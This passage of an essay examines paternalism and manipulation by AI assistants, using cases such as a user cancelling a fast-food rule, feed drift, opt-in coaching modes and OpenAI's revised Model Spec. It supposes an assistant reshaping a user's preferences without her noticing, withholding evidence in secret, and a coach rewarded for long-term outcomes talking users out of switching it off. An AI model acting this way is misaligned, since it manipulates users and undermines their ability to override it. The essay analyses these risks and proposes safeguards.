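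1. She craves a burger and still wishes she didn't.
2. She has thought again, perhaps because her health has improved, and no longer wants the rule.
3. The assistant has spent months soothing her worries, so she no longer sees any reason for the rule.

Her second-order preferences show whether she has a craving or has changed her mind. The assistant has a good reason to hold her to the rule as long as she still wants to be someone who avoids fast food.

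A delay could help the assistant find out whether Alice is acting on a craving or a considered decision. For instance, she could agree at the start that cancelling the rule takes effect the next morning, when a craving would usually have passed. This resembles what Dworkin calls soft paternalism. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does.

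Neither the delay nor Alice's second-order preferences help if the assistant has soothed her worries away. In the paper's version of that story, she is "truly satisfied" and endorses the assistant's influence. She wants the burger and is content to want it, so the assistant has changed both levels of preference, as Ashton and Franklin feared a system might. The developer would have to examine what the assistant had been telling her for months to detect this, because her present wishes contain no sign of it.

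Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about such cases, because people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of which self should count. A friend in the assistant's position would probably ask Alice what had changed, but the assistant, unlike a friend, has a training objective that improves when she stops worrying.

### Hidden influence

If users' verdicts are unreliable, designers can look at how a change came about. Someone who gives up on a crash diet because an assistant explained that people often regain the weight has little to complain about. If the assistant had instead secretly left out every study that favoured the diet, they might have a complaint, even if giving it up left them better off.

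Many people would call the secret omission manipulation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden, whether it must be intentional, and whether the manipulator's motive matters. The two-topic feed counts as manipulation on some accounts and not on others, because users can't see its influence but nobody intended that influence.

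The entry suggests a more limited test for hidden nudges. A nudge limits someone's autonomy if, once they learned about it, they would reject its influence and it would stop working. A company could apply this test to gradual drift by telling a random group of users that their interest in crash diets had risen from 52% to 82%, and offering to reset their feeds. Users who accepted would be rejecting the influence. The test would miss Bob after his conversion, because he would be delighted with how the system had changed him.

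Telling people about an influence doesn't necessarily protect them from it. In a 2014 study of choices about end-of-life care, a default remained just as effective after people learned that someone had chosen it because defaults usually work. This is good news for designers who want to be open about their nudges, but it also means that a company can't neutralize its feed's influence by adding a notice. The entry makes a similar point about governments, which would still be acting objectionably if they announced subliminal messages before broadcasting them.

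Companies also cannot simply ask users whether a system manipulated them. In a series of experiments, people on the political left supported nudges when researchers illustrated them with liberal aims and opposed the same nudges when the aims were conservative, while people on the right did the opposite. A user's answer would therefore depend partly on whether they liked how the system had changed them, and the system may have influenced that judgment too.

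### Choosing a mode and overriding it

Anderson and colleagues want assistants to offer a mode trained on long-term well-being, and they take the charge of paternalism seriously. The mode would be opt-in. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, using the user's stated goals or the relevant evidence. Users could overrule it, change the goal or leave the mode at any time, and providers would disclose what each mode was optimized for.

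By Dworkin's conditions, a coach that challenges someone who asked for coaching isn't paternalistic, because the user consented by opting in. But that consent covers only what the user agreed to. Someone who wants a coach to question their career plans hasn't agreed to let it withhold information about diets.

It helps when an assistant states its reasons, because users can check them. If the assistant objects to a plan because "you said in March that you wanted to stop drinking on weeknights", the user can correct it or say that the goal has changed. If it just became less helpful whenever someone mentioned wine, the user would have no claim to correct or dispute.

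The right to override is less secure under long-term training. If the coach is rewarded for how users fare in three months, and users who switch it off tend to do worse, it has an incentive to talk them out of switching it off. Developers could reduce this problem by treating the decision to override as delicate state, so that the coach earns no reward for influencing it. They could also put the switch in a settings menu that the coach can't see.

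Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in still leaves some paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface framing steer people. They want outsiders to be able to audit these design choices. Defaults can have a large effect, as when Meta hid like counts by default. Many of the people a well-being mode would help will never try it if it is off by default. If it is on, most people will probably keep it and, like Mary with her health plan, may say they prefer it. A provider could make every new user choose, but labels such as "coach" and "concierge" would still favour one option.

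### Users who limit their own use

Users can also limit their own drift, which avoids paternalism because nobody else decides for them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies this in a mathematical model where opinions run from −1 to 1. When a user clicks on a recommendation, their next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the current opinions of people around them and the recommendation. When they don't click, the recommendation is left out of the average. "Reactive" users click less often each time they find that they have drifted too far from their original opinion.

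In a simplified case with no friends and with weights chosen for illustration, a user's opinion starts at 0 and the feed always recommends content at 1. After each click, the new opinion is 0.3 times the previous one plus 0.2. If the user always clicks, their opinion moves to 0.2, then 0.26, and settles at about 0.29. If they instead halve their chance of clicking whenever their opinion is at least 0.25 from its starting point, they reach that threshold after two clicks. Their opinion falls back towards 0 whenever they skip a recommendation.

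But the reactive user never goes back to clicking more. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that the user's chance of clicking eventually falls to zero if constant clicking would push them past the threshold. In the simplified case, if each click is worth 1 to the user, they would prefer that outcome to clicking forever only if they gave more than about 78% of the weight to keeping their original opinion. Most people probably want a feed they can keep using.

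The model also assumes that users know how far they have drifted and that their opinions recover when they stop clicking. In the two-topic feed, each session moves a user by only half a point. A user who tolerated a ten-point shift would have to stop after 20 sessions, but they have no obvious way to keep track of the drift. And stopping wouldn't restore their original interests. A provider could at least help users track the drift by showing them how their feed had changed since they joined.

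### What OpenAI tells its models

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect.

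The emphasis on intent and agency counts against strong paternalism. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says the company values human autonomy and doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. But a model that helps people choose for themselves shouldn't simply give them whatever they ask for. For example, pointing out that a user has asked for the same reassurance every evening for a month could strengthen their ability to choose.

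This guidance describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and a company could endorse all of it while still training on immediate ratings. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully meet the new Spec and is exploring training methods to help them meet it. It also compares OpenAI's approach to Anthropic's use of a written constitution to guide its models.

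Alice's request would be a good test of OpenAI's Model Spec. Newsroom America reports that a new subsection covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer, which gives the model a reason to consider her original rule. Respect for her agency is a reason to let her cancel it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples are little help with difficult cases because several considerations already settle the answers. An example in which the same user gives two sincere and opposite instructions a month apart would help more.
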